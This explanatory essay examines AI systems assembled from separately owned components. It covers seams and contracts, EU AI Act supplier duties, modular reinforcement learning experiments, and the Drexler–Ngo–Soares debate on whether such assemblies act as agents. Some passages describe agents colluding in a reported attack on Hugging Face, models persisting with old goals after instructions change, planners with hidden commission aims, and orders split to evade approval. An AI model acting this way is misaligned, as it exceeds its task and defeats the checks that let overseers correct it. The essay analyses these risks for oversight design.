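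For the lamps, A's component would have to send the certificate number, the standard it covers and its expiry date, instead of "Certified: yes". The certificate for office procedures would have failed the check before B's component received the offer. If the company later wanted to require a second standard, it would edit the rules at the boundary and test them on old orders, and no owner would have to retrain anything.

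Schuler and colleagues use the example of an office assistant that has to follow a new approval rule. A developer who had trained the old rule into one large model might have to retrain the model and test all of it again. In a chain of prompts, the rule may be scattered, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy. If the system has seams between components, the developer changes one set of rules, repeats the tests at that boundary, and can go back to the previous version if something goes wrong.

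Seams are also meant to limit the effects of replacing a component. If the interface stays the same, only the new component and the contracts next to it should need fresh tests. For components with uncertain outputs, the contract can include statistical properties, such as how often an estimate must be correct. If B's contract stated that at most 15% of offers should come from overseas suppliers, the company could count them each week and see that A's update had broken the assumption. But someone would first have to realise that this share mattered.

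Kang and colleagues propose similar requirements. Their ten criteria include structured and validated messages, components that can be replaced and tested independently, and updates that are versioned and reversible. A central "control plane" enforces policies, and authorised people can override critical decisions. When components have separate owners, the assembler cannot guarantee that some of these criteria are met. An update to a hosted model, for example, is reversible only if the model's owner keeps the old version. Kang and colleagues also want components to have no hidden dependencies, but B's reliance on a certain mix of suppliers was hidden from both A and B.

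Both papers propose designs but do not measure how much drift those designs prevent. Schuler and colleagues say that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee that all later reasoning is complete. They also consider the practical tools for building seams an open problem.

### Valid steps that add up to drift

A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that checks on single steps miss the main problem. A system may retrieve information that is relevant but incomplete, draw a plausible conclusion from it, and act on that conclusion successfully. The result then becomes part of the context for the next decision. Every step can pass its check while the sequence moves away from what the user wanted. The commentary concludes that control planes provide "structure, but not assurance", and that adding more validation only moves the problem to later in the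 process.

The commentary gives no data, and its conclusion about validation seems too strong. A check on the certificate would have stopped the lamp order, and there is no reason to think that the same fault would have reappeared later. Checks can also cover sequences of orders. If orders above 500 euros need a manager's approval, the assistant could split a 1,200-euro order into three orders of 400 euros, none of which needs approval. A rule that adds up the week's orders from one supplier would catch them.

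The objection is stronger when nobody can say in advance which sequences are wrong. No single purchase of the 520-euro paper breaks a rule, and urgent deadlines may explain several such purchases in a month. The company would need to look at how its purchases change over time. O'Reilly suggests watching for changes in how the system handles similar situations, growing variation in its decisions, and a widening gap between expected and observed outcomes. The company would respond while the system keeps running, for instance by narrowing the available actions or adding a targeted check.

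The two positions are fairly compatible, because the company would need a seam's records to see a trend. It could rerun its saved orders every month and compare both the purchases and the share of decisions that each component made. The monthly comparison would have caught the shift to faster paper in the spring, and the seam would have caught the missing certificate on the first order, but the company could not have used either to determine whether faster paper was worth the money.

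### What EU law requires of component suppliers

The assembler's ability to apply these controls depends heavily on what component owners must tell it. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates part of this relationship for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. The Act puts most duties on the system's *provider*, roughly the party that develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In an assembly, the provider would normally be the assembler.

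Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

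A party can also become a provider by changing somebody else's system. If the company turned a general-purpose assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, it would take over the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

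None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the Council of the EU's text (2026), Article 25 and the other duties in its section apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendment also makes breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) subject to administrative fines.

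The purchasing company could rely on Article 25 if it assembled a recruitment system from three owners' components, but not for an assistant that buys office paper, which would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

Even then, the written agreement may be hard to obtain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider may not know all of its suppliers' suppliers. He recommends passing information along existing contracts. If B's component used another firm's language model, the company would ask B, and B would ask the other firm. He would also limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

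This would be more workable than separate agreements with everyone, but Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain must tell B, so the company would depend on B's own contracts. His paper is one of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which sell or use many such components, though he is responsible for its conclusions.

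High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear when an owner's update to one component changes the design of the whole system, or when it counts as a "substantial modification", which can make the party responsible for it the new provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modifications and on responsibilities along the value chain.

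### What an assembler can ask for in a contract

The purchasing company can still negotiate terms that no law requires. Schnurr's proposals for high-risk systems are a useful starting point. A supplier might provide:

- the component's intended purpose, known risks and the scope of its tests
- its average performance and how much this varies between uses
- events that could make its performance worse
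- notice of significant changes, updates and security patches
- relevant logs, if the company suspects a fault
- reports of serious incidents, including those in other customers' systems

Suppliers have to volunteer some of this information, because the company can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of. Other information is useful only in response to a question, such as why a particular delivery estimate was wrong. Schnurr therefore recommends that agreements cover both. He suggests that when a supplier won't share secrets with a customer, a trusted third party could check them and report the result.

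The company could also ask Owner A to keep each old version available for three months after an update, so that the company can run the same orders on both versions. It could ask Owner B for six months' notice before withdrawing its component, and for the right to refuse an update that fails the agreed tests. A large vendor may not grant such terms to a small customer, and keeping old versions running costs money.

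Public bodies in the EU have model clauses for buying AI. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, with one template for high-risk systems and another for the rest. In the high-risk template from the Public Buyers Community (2025), a change after delivery counts as a substantial modification if the supplier did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. An assembler that sold its system to a public body on these terms would be the supplier, and could have to answer for an update that Owner A made without telling it, unless its contract with A required notice.

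A contract with an owner can settle only some of what affects the system. Owner A can promise to keep its version fixed, but it can't promise how many orders the company's allocator will send it or how B's component will respond to its shortlists. Schnurr similarly argues that interaction among several agents can produce new behaviour, so assessing the risks usually requires examining the whole system.

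Some suppliers will have no contract. An agent may call a search engine or another web service while it works, and the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases. The assembler can only restrict how much depends on the service's answers. For example, the purchasing company could let its assistant use a search engine to find lamp suppliers but accept a safety certificate only from the official register.

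## Measured differences from a single learned policy

The purchasing company would need few of these contracts if it trained one model to make every decision. Researchers have compared single learned policies with assemblies of components on learning speed, adaptation to a changed task, conflicts between goals, final performance and cost. Almost all of these comparisons test modularity but not separate ownership, because one team built every component.

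### Switching from one goal to another

In 2020, Chang and colleagues tested their cloned Vickrey society, in which components and their duplicates bid for the right to act, on a small navigation task called Two Rooms. An agent must open a red door and then reach a green or blue goal. The researchers first trained three *options*, small policies that each carry out one part of a task: opening the door, walking to the green goal and walking to the blue goal. At first they rewarded only the green goal, and then they switched the reward to the blue one.

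Two single policies served as baselines for the society. One chose every movement itself and never learned the task. The other is the more useful comparison because it chose among the same three options as the society. The society needed less experience than this second policy to learn the first task and adapted significantly faster when the reward switched.

The switch calls for only a small change in behaviour, because opening the door is as useful as before. Chang and colleagues suspect that the society adapts faster because each component learns from its own payments, whereas the overall return affects all the weights of a single policy together. To test this, they measured how much the weights changed during adaptation, and found that more of the single policy's weights changed, and by larger amounts.

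The researchers call this result "suggestive". The evidence is indirect because a small change to a few weights can greatly alter a network's behaviour. Training changed only the bids, so a company that stopped caring about fast delivery and wanted only low prices could reuse its components in this way only if one of them was already good at finding low prices.

### Changing one decision and leaving the others alone

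A year later, Chang and colleagues published a test for independent feedback, which is meant to establish whether training can change one decision without altering the others. The test relies on *algorithmic independence*. Two pieces of data are algorithmically independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone write a shorter program that produces the other.

Nobody can compute algorithmic independence in general. Chang and colleagues therefore draw the learning algorithm as a diagram that shows which quantities determine which others, and check whether the feedback signals for two decisions share a hidden intermediate quantity. A developer can run this check before training.

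Policy-gradient methods fail the check because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Suppose the purchasing assistant accepts an offer with a probability of 0.6, asks for another quote with 0.3 and cancels the order with 0.1. It accepts, and the result earns −1. The simplest policy-gradient update then changes the scores behind the three probabilities in these proportions:

| Action | Change in score |
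|---|---|
| Accept | −0.4 |
| Ask for a quote | +0.3 |
| Cancel | +0.1 |

The assistant becomes more likely to cancel even though it has learned nothing about cancelling. Q-learning with a separate value for each action would change only the value of accepting.

Chang and colleagues sort learning methods as follows:

| Method | Independent feedback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | All the action probabilities share one total |
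| Q-values learned from several steps at once | No | Signals for different steps share a sum of estimated returns |
| Q-values learned one step at a time | Yes, without cycles | Each signal depends on one reward and the value of the next state |

Cycles cause a problem because they let two decisions lead to the same state, whose value then affects both signals. The decisions must also have separate weights. Q-learning and Sarsa meet this condition when they store their values in a table, and the cloned society meets it with neural networks. A standard deep Q-network doesn't meet it because one network calculates the values of all the actions, but a developer could give each action its own network.

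The paper then tests whether independence speeds up adaptation. Each learner first mastered a task that required two or three correct decisions in a row, then faced a version in which exactly one decision had to change. The learners were the cloned society, a popular policy-gradient method called PPO, and a variant of PPO that had a separate network for each action but no independent feedback.

The society adapted fastest in all nine new tasks, each run ten times, although it had learned the original tasks at about the same speed as PPO. The difference was largest when the last of three decisions changed, with the society 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. The PPO variant seemed to unlearn its first two decisions, which were still correct, and then had to relearn them.

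In a test of forgetting, the learners trained on one task, then on a second that needed different decisions, then on the first again. The society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but the variant with separate networks did just as well. Separate weights seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting here, while independent feedback made the difference in the first test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to predict which of the two will matter more in a given case.

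Separately owned components normally have separate weights. But if their owners trained them all on one shared score, as Cao and colleagues did with their search system, the components would not have independent feedback.

The tests also favoured modular learning, because they were tiny problems in which only one decision needed to change. A new purchasing policy might affect every decision, in which case independence would help less or not at all. Chang and colleagues also point out that even the society's components lose their independence over many updates, because parts that learn to work together must come to depend on one another.

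### Balancing several needs at once

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent with four bodily needs, such as food and water. The agent moves around a grid where each resource is concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource falls steadily, and it tries to keep all four levels at 5. Staying beside the food therefore satisfies one need while the other three get worse.

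The single network received one reward for all four needs. The modular agent had four Q-learning networks, one for each need, and added their Q-values as in Q-decomposition. Both designs had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, received the same information and trained for 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for both, so this choice didn't favour the modular agent.

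The modular agent reached stable levels sooner, while the single network overshot them at first. The modular agent also needed less *exploration*, the random moves that let a learner discover better actions. The single network improved with a long initial period of random moves, but the modular agent matched or outperformed the best single networks with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the components makes up for the missing randomness, because when the water component determines the action, the agent goes to places the food component wouldn't have chosen.

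Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, far outside its usual range. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, but the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This looks like strong evidence for separate components, but the rewards may explain much of it. Both designs received a reward for reducing a measure of unmet need. If $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from its target, the single network's measure was

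$$D=\sqrt{d_1^4+d_2^4+d_3^4+d_4^4}$$

while each component's measure was just $d_i^2$. Suppose the food level is 1 away from its target and the agent corrects it. If all the other levels are on target, the reward is 1 in both designs. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, however, $d_4$ is 15, and the single network's reward for the same correction is $\sqrt{15^4+1}-15^2$, or about 0.002. The food component still receives 1. If the researchers kept using this formula after the change, the single network had almost no reason to look after the other needs. A single network rewarded for the sum of the four separate measures would have been a fairer comparison.

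Combining goals into one number too early is still a risk, including for a company that writes one reward for everything. But the four needs also had the same target, the same starting level and the same reward formula. These are ideal conditions for adding up Q-values, and components from independent owners would rarely meet them.

### An insect-inspired controller

Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, divided a controller into parts loosely based on insect brains. The agent must find food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Separate modules handle sensing, heading and memory, and four local controllers propose movements to stabilise, avoid, approach or explore. A learned arbiter weights the proposals and adds them up.

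Staples compared this design with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and a feedforward network, which has no memory. All three trained with PPO for the same number of updates. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Parameters | Average score over six runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired | 476,063 | −2,799 | 964 |
| Recurrent network | 464,133 | −3,778 | 628 |
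| Feedforward network | 438,021 | −4,728 | 772 |

The feedforward network is a weak baseline because its training was unstable. The recurrent network is a better baseline, but the modular controller's lead of 979 points over it is only about 2.1 times the standard error. With six runs each, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The designs finished in the same order in an earlier experiment with three runs, but all three scored much better (−515, −987 and −2,880). The recurrent network in that experiment did far better than the modular controller in the later one.

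None of the controllers in the six-run experiment mastered the task. The paper's reward formula deducts at least 25 points for each step an agent spends very close to the predator, so an average score of −2,799 implies roughly a hundred such steps in an episode of at most 256.

By the end of training, the arbiter gave almost all the weight to a single local controller at each step. Staples cautions that this doesn't guarantee that the right controller takes over at the right moment. All the modules trained on one joint objective, so the experiment tests how to arrange a single network and doesn't involve components with separate objectives.

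*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that single-network agents given ten times as much training as before improved on tasks they hadn't met in training, but still did worse than the modular agents. The paper attributes the modular agents' advantage to how well their design fitted those particular tasks. An assembler of separately owned components has less freedom to find a good fit, since the boundaries between components depend largely on what each firm sells.

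### One language-model agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison for language models. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which newer ones have since replaced, and gave all the systems the same tools and task instructions. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *independent* agents, which work alone before the system joins their outputs together
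- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results
- a *decentralised* team, in which the agents debate with one another
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly

Success rates, averaged over the models, varied widely between tasks:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
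| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

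Using several agents changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the tasks and teams. Earlier results on final performance are also mixed. FlexOlmo scored below a model trained jointly on all the data, and *Economy of Minds* on average beat one unrestricted agent in financial research but lost to one in mathematics.

Kim and colleagues found that teams usually helped little once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but it is a rough guide. Decentralised teams outperformed a single agent on office tasks even though the single agent scored 62.9%, and no team helped much on command-line tasks even though a single agent solved only 34.4%.

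The researchers also fitted a formula for choosing the best design, which was right for 87% of the cases they had held back. On web research with three newer models, it always predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but other teams beat it in each case. Teams still helped these models, though by very different amounts. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%.

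Kim and colleagues found that teams of independent agents failed 63.0% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for a single agent, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but they derived that figure from the systems' logs as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause.

### The cost of coordination

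Teams needed many more *turns*, or rounds of reasoning and response, to reach about the same average success rate:

| System | Success rate | Turns per task | Success per token, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

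Kim and colleagues state that they gave all the systems the same total number of reasoning tokens, but their other figures don't fit this. A single agent and a centralised team had almost equal success rates. If they had also used equally many tokens, they would have been almost equally efficient, but the single agent was about three times as efficient. The paper also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The step limits were unequal too, since a single agent could take at most ten steps, while the three working agents in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them.

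The teams may therefore have succeeded in financial analysis partly because they did more work, and a single agent with a larger budget might have closed some of the gap. The losses in the Minecraft task are more convincing because the teams did worse despite working longer.

Measuring cost per agent can also make larger teams look less expensive than they are. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents in its application-development tasks, but the total, which the assembler pays for, kept rising as the team grew. When the components have different owners, the assembler would also have to pay to negotiate contracts and test updates, costs that none of these experiments included.

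### Mixing models from different vendors

Kim and colleagues built one team with models from two vendors, in which a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator directed agents running on GPT-5. The team solved 17% of the web research tasks, 20 percentage points less than a centralised team that used a single strong model throughout. The mixture of vendors may not explain the gap, because the same orchestrator did almost as badly, at 18%, when it directed agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model from its own vendor.

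Even this team had only one effective owner. The researchers wrote every agent's instructions, gave all the agents the same task and kept the models fixed. Neither Google nor OpenAI tuned its model for the team, set a price for its share of the work or updated the model between tests. A company that bought both components could expect the vendors to do all three.

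## Whether an assembly of components acts as one agent

An assembly can match a single learned policy on a test and still be easier or harder to correct afterwards. The company can change what the purchasing assistant buys by changing its instructions if the assistant has no goal beyond the current order, but an assistant that as a whole pursues a lasting goal of its own may work around the change. Such an assistant would be an agent in a strong sense, though "agent" has no agreed definition. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) uses an informal test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this test, anything that is easier to predict when we treat it as having beliefs and desires is an agent, including cats and countries.

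### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI need not take the form of one agent. He describes *comprehensive AI services*, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Drexler regards general intelligence as the ability to develop new services, and a pool of development services could have that ability. Some would propose products and others would build, test or criticise them, without any of them needing a goal beyond its current task.

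Drexler starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a rational agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A system can satisfy this theory and still perform only a narrow task. A translation program whose task ends once it has translated a sentence gains nothing from acquiring more computers, however capable it is, so capability alone doesn't create long-term aims. He adds that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

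A vote shows how this can happen. Suppose three components rank three paper suppliers and choose between any two by majority:

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. A utility function over the suppliers would need $u(X)>u(Y)>u(Z)>u(X)$, which is impossible.

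With a different allocator, the same components could behave like one maximiser. An arbiter that adds up accurate value estimates and picks the option with the highest total is maximising that total, and a society of truthful bidders can match a single optimal policy. Drexler is right that an assembly need not act as a single maximiser, but some allocators are designed to make it act as one. He also accepts that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and he lists unintended agent-like behaviour among the risks of his model.

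### What he describes and what he recommends

Drexler presents the services model as both a description and a recommendation. He claims that developers already build task-focused systems and combine them, that this approach can extend to every task, including AI research, and that a unified, self-modifying agent would offer buyers little extra value. He recommends that developers deliberately stick to this pattern, set limits on each task, keep the systems that develop AI separate from the products, and have competing services check one another.

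He considers it fortunate that the two fit together, because developers will more readily adopt safety measures that don't slow them down. If unified agents turned out to be cheaper or better, the recommendation might still be sound, but companies would have to accept higher costs or worse performance to follow it.

Drexler's description has partly held up. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler points to the spread of systems in which some models direct specialised agents. However, these agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions. In 2023, Drexler conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about the complexity of building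 a single general system, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

He adapted the design to these models in *The Open Agency Model*. In an *open agency*, several models propose plans in response to a prompt, independent models help people compare the plans, and other components carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and deadlines. The prompt supplies the goal, so a planning model has no lasting goal to protect.

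The company might ask eight models how to furnish a new office for 40,000 euros and then pick a plan. Picking one of eight conveys at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits of information about what the company wants, while a one-page plan contains thousands of bits. A commenter on Drexler's essay calculated that a choice among four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits. The prompt and any requests for revision convey more, but the models still determine most of the details. If all eight models tend to choose the same furniture chain, the company can't remove that bias by choosing among their plans.

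### Ngo: tasks that do not split cleanly

Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write that essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. It is hard to see which service would hold that impression, or what it would pass to a service that wrote essays.

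Ngo allows that advanced AI may be modular, but he objects to requiring that people specify each module's role and interface, or even understand them. Systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming hand-designed ones on simpler tasks, and he expects the gap to matter more on harder tasks. He also expects developers to merge services that need the same abilities.

Even if every module stays within its task, something has to combine the modules for new work. Ngo calls this an *overseer*, and in an assembly it would be a very capable allocator. It would need broad knowledge and enough time to carry out long plans, so it might use the other modules for a goal of its own. Competition would also push people out, including a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy. The remaining system might then receive an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder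 value, which Ngo reports Drexler agrees would be dangerous. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored.

Drexler defends specialised parts in his report on grounds of quality. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds. He also allows components to be closely integrated in their internal representations, so he doesn't require a readable message at every boundary. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, their disagreement would be about how much performance is lost by dividing the system.

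Existing experiments only roughly show how much performance is lost when a system can't learn its own interfaces. Kim and colleagues' teams of language models did well at financial analysis and badly in Minecraft, which fits Ngo's view of tasks that don't split. But the systems didn't do equal amounts of work, so we can't attribute the difference to the interfaces alone. A cleaner test would give two systems the same data and computing power and let only one learn its own interfaces. A small difference in performance on tasks like writing a long report would count against Ngo, and a difference that grew as models improved would count against Drexler.

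Ngo's argument also depends on somebody being able to build the unified competitor. When owners refuse to share their data and weights, nobody can train one model on everything they have. A company may then prefer an assembly even if its interfaces reduce performance somewhat.

### Soares: one capable component

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, argues that dividing a system into services leads to one of two bad outcomes. Either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, and so don't matter much, or one of them is generally intelligent enough to pose the whole *alignment problem*, the problem of making a capable AI pursue what people intend.

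Drexler's design avoids the first outcome because its services don't have to be weak. The open agency model divides roles rather than abilities, and an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. He addresses the second by limiting what a capable component can do by itself. Such a component may propose a plan, but other components check the plan and different ones carry it out.

This protection fails if the components collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and lists conditions that make it harder:

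- many components would have to take part
- the scheme fails if even one of them refuses
- the components have different histories and objectives
- each makes a single decision, mostly unseen by the others
- they don't all know the same facts about their situation

Diversity among critics affects how much a second one helps. Suppose two critics each miss 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad plans get past both, but if they miss the same plans, 10% do and the second critic adds nothing. The company could measure this by planting flawed plans and counting how many get past both critics. Buying the critics from different vendors might help, but less so if both vendors use the same underlying model.

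An incident in July 2026 shows how a large group can act together when these conditions are missing. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and most of those active on the message board joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Collusion should be harder among so many agents, but these had a common channel, one developer ran them all, and the attack didn't need every agent to take part. The paper compares the spread of the behaviour to that of a disease, so tests of single agents might not have predicted it. The incident is a reason not to assume that a real system will satisfy Drexler's list, though it doesn't refute the list itself. It is weaker evidence about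 components from different owners, which may have no such channel and less in common.

One defender of a related design replies to Soares differently. In that design, the most capable component works towards a formal specification, and other software checks its plans against the specification. The defender accepts that the design bypasses the alignment problem, if solving that problem means building a system that humanity could safely defer to forever. The design is a stopgap for use while nobody knows how to build such a system.

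Soares's second outcome is a problem for Drexler only if the other components can't contain the most capable one. The objection would lose much of its force if weaker critics reliably caught a much stronger model's deliberate errors, and would gain force if they caught fewer as the difference in ability grew.

### Services trained end to end

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a summary of Drexler's report, and a commenter on it questioned the sharp contrast between separate services and a single trained system. In the commenter's example, a language service supplies a keyboard's auto-correction, several text classifiers and a translation program. It would make sense for these customers to send their errors back so that the language service could improve. Developers could then train the entire network *end to end*, adjusting every part to reduce one overall error $L$:

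$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters of service $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment. When a service makes random choices, developers can't calculate the adjustment exactly, but they can often estimate it. The commenter conjectured that a network of services trained this way is equivalent to some utility-maximising agent, but doubted that real service networks would fit this description well, partly because some services create new ones.

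Shah broadly agreed that there is a range of cases between the two extremes. He thought the main problem would be opacity, because the services would develop an internal language that suited them but was harder for people to read. The role drift that Cao and colleagues measured is a similar problem, although the components they studied still exchanged ordinary text.

The conjecture is trivially true if the utility function can be anything. If it assigns 1 to whatever the network does and 0 to everything else, the network maximises utility by definition. The formula doesn't guarantee the more useful claim that the trained network also pursues its training objective in new situations. Drexler points out that a reward in reinforcement learning is a signal for adjusting a system, and the trained system need not seek it. An assistant trained to buy cheap paper might have learned only to prefer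 the supplier that was cheapest during training.

The company could test the conjecture by having that supplier raise its price. If the assistant switched to another cheap supplier, the conjecture would gain some support. If the components began to work toward different goals whenever conditions changed, that would count against it.

Separate ownership blocks the direct form of this training, because A's owner won't usually let error signals from B's component adjust its weights. But if each owner tries several versions and keeps the one that most improves the company's score, the components all still move towards one objective, though more slowly. Refusing to share weights therefore doesn't stop an assembly from becoming more like a single trained system. Paying each owner for its own job instead of the common score would do more to prevent this.

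### An agent whose parts are not agents

Even if its components were not trained together, an assembly may behave like an agent because different components supply what an agent needs. *Decomposing Agency* distinguishes four features of an agent: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the capacity to act. In a person these are closely connected, but organisations often separate them. A firm as a legal entity has the goal of making money for its shareholders. Its board makes plans using information from employees, and other employees carry them out.

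A version of the purchasing assistant could divide the features like this:

| Feature | Where it sits |
|---|---|
| Goal | A file with the company's instructions: "Keep every office supplied at the lowest cost" |
| Awareness of the situation | A's records of prices, B's delivery forecasts and the company's stock count |
| Planning | A language model that suggests orders when it receives the goal and the records |
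| Capacity to act | C's payment component |

The file can't do anything, the records have no goal, the planner only answers requests, and the payment component pays whatever the order specifies. But if a simple program connects them and runs every morning, the assistant will reorder paper before it runs out and replace a supplier that closes. The easiest way to predict the assistant's behaviour is to assume it wants to keep the offices supplied. So Drexler's claim that no single component needs a lasting goal can be true even when the assembly as a whole has one.

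This agent may be easier to correct than one whose goal is spread through the weights of a network, because the company can edit the file. However, *Decomposing Agency* warns that a strong general planner may be hard to build without giving it some aims of its own, and that a developer might add hidden aims on purpose. For example, the planner's owner might train it to prefer suppliers that pay a commission. The orders would then serve this second aim, even though the file still contained the company's goal.

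One test would be to change the file and see whether the orders change too. Some language models would probably fail it. Two models in *Inherited Goal Drift* kept pursuing their old goal after their instructions changed. Part of that goal was in effect stored in the record of the earlier conversation. An assembler that wants to be able to change the goal would have to clear or edit such records as well as the file.

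### Groups with goals of their own

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take up Drexler's picture of distributed capability but not his reassurance about goals. They argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report while others search for news, extract figures from company filings and run the calculations. They add that such a network could become a *group agent*, like a corporation, with motives different from its members'.

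They propose to recognise patchwork AGI by what the network can do. Overseers would look for groups that routinely solve a broad range of problems none of their members could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These are signs of capability and coordination, but they don't establish that the group has a lasting goal. The team in their example, for instance, could write excellent reports but stop working after each one.

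Testing whether an assembly has a goal requires seeing how it responds to obstacles. Drexler uses *tropism*, the biological term for growth towards something such as light, for system-wide tendencies that come from local incentives. Suppose an assistant buys paper for a company, and each component's owner earns one euro per order and keeps whichever version of the component earns more. Over several updates, the assistant starts buying smaller packs, and orders rise from 20 to 30 a month, though no component has the goal of placing more orders. If the company bans small packs, this tropism will disappear until the owners have tuned their components again. If the components instead immediately found another way to split the orders, it would make more sense to treat the assembly as an agent.

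A tropism can still be hard to stop. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a system of well-behaved parts may drift as a whole, and that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be very hard to redirect. In a separate exchange about the essay, another commenter argued that people would identify deceptive components from logs and stop using those components. That works when one component is at fault, but in the example every component might pass its own tests, so the company would have to change the fee instead.

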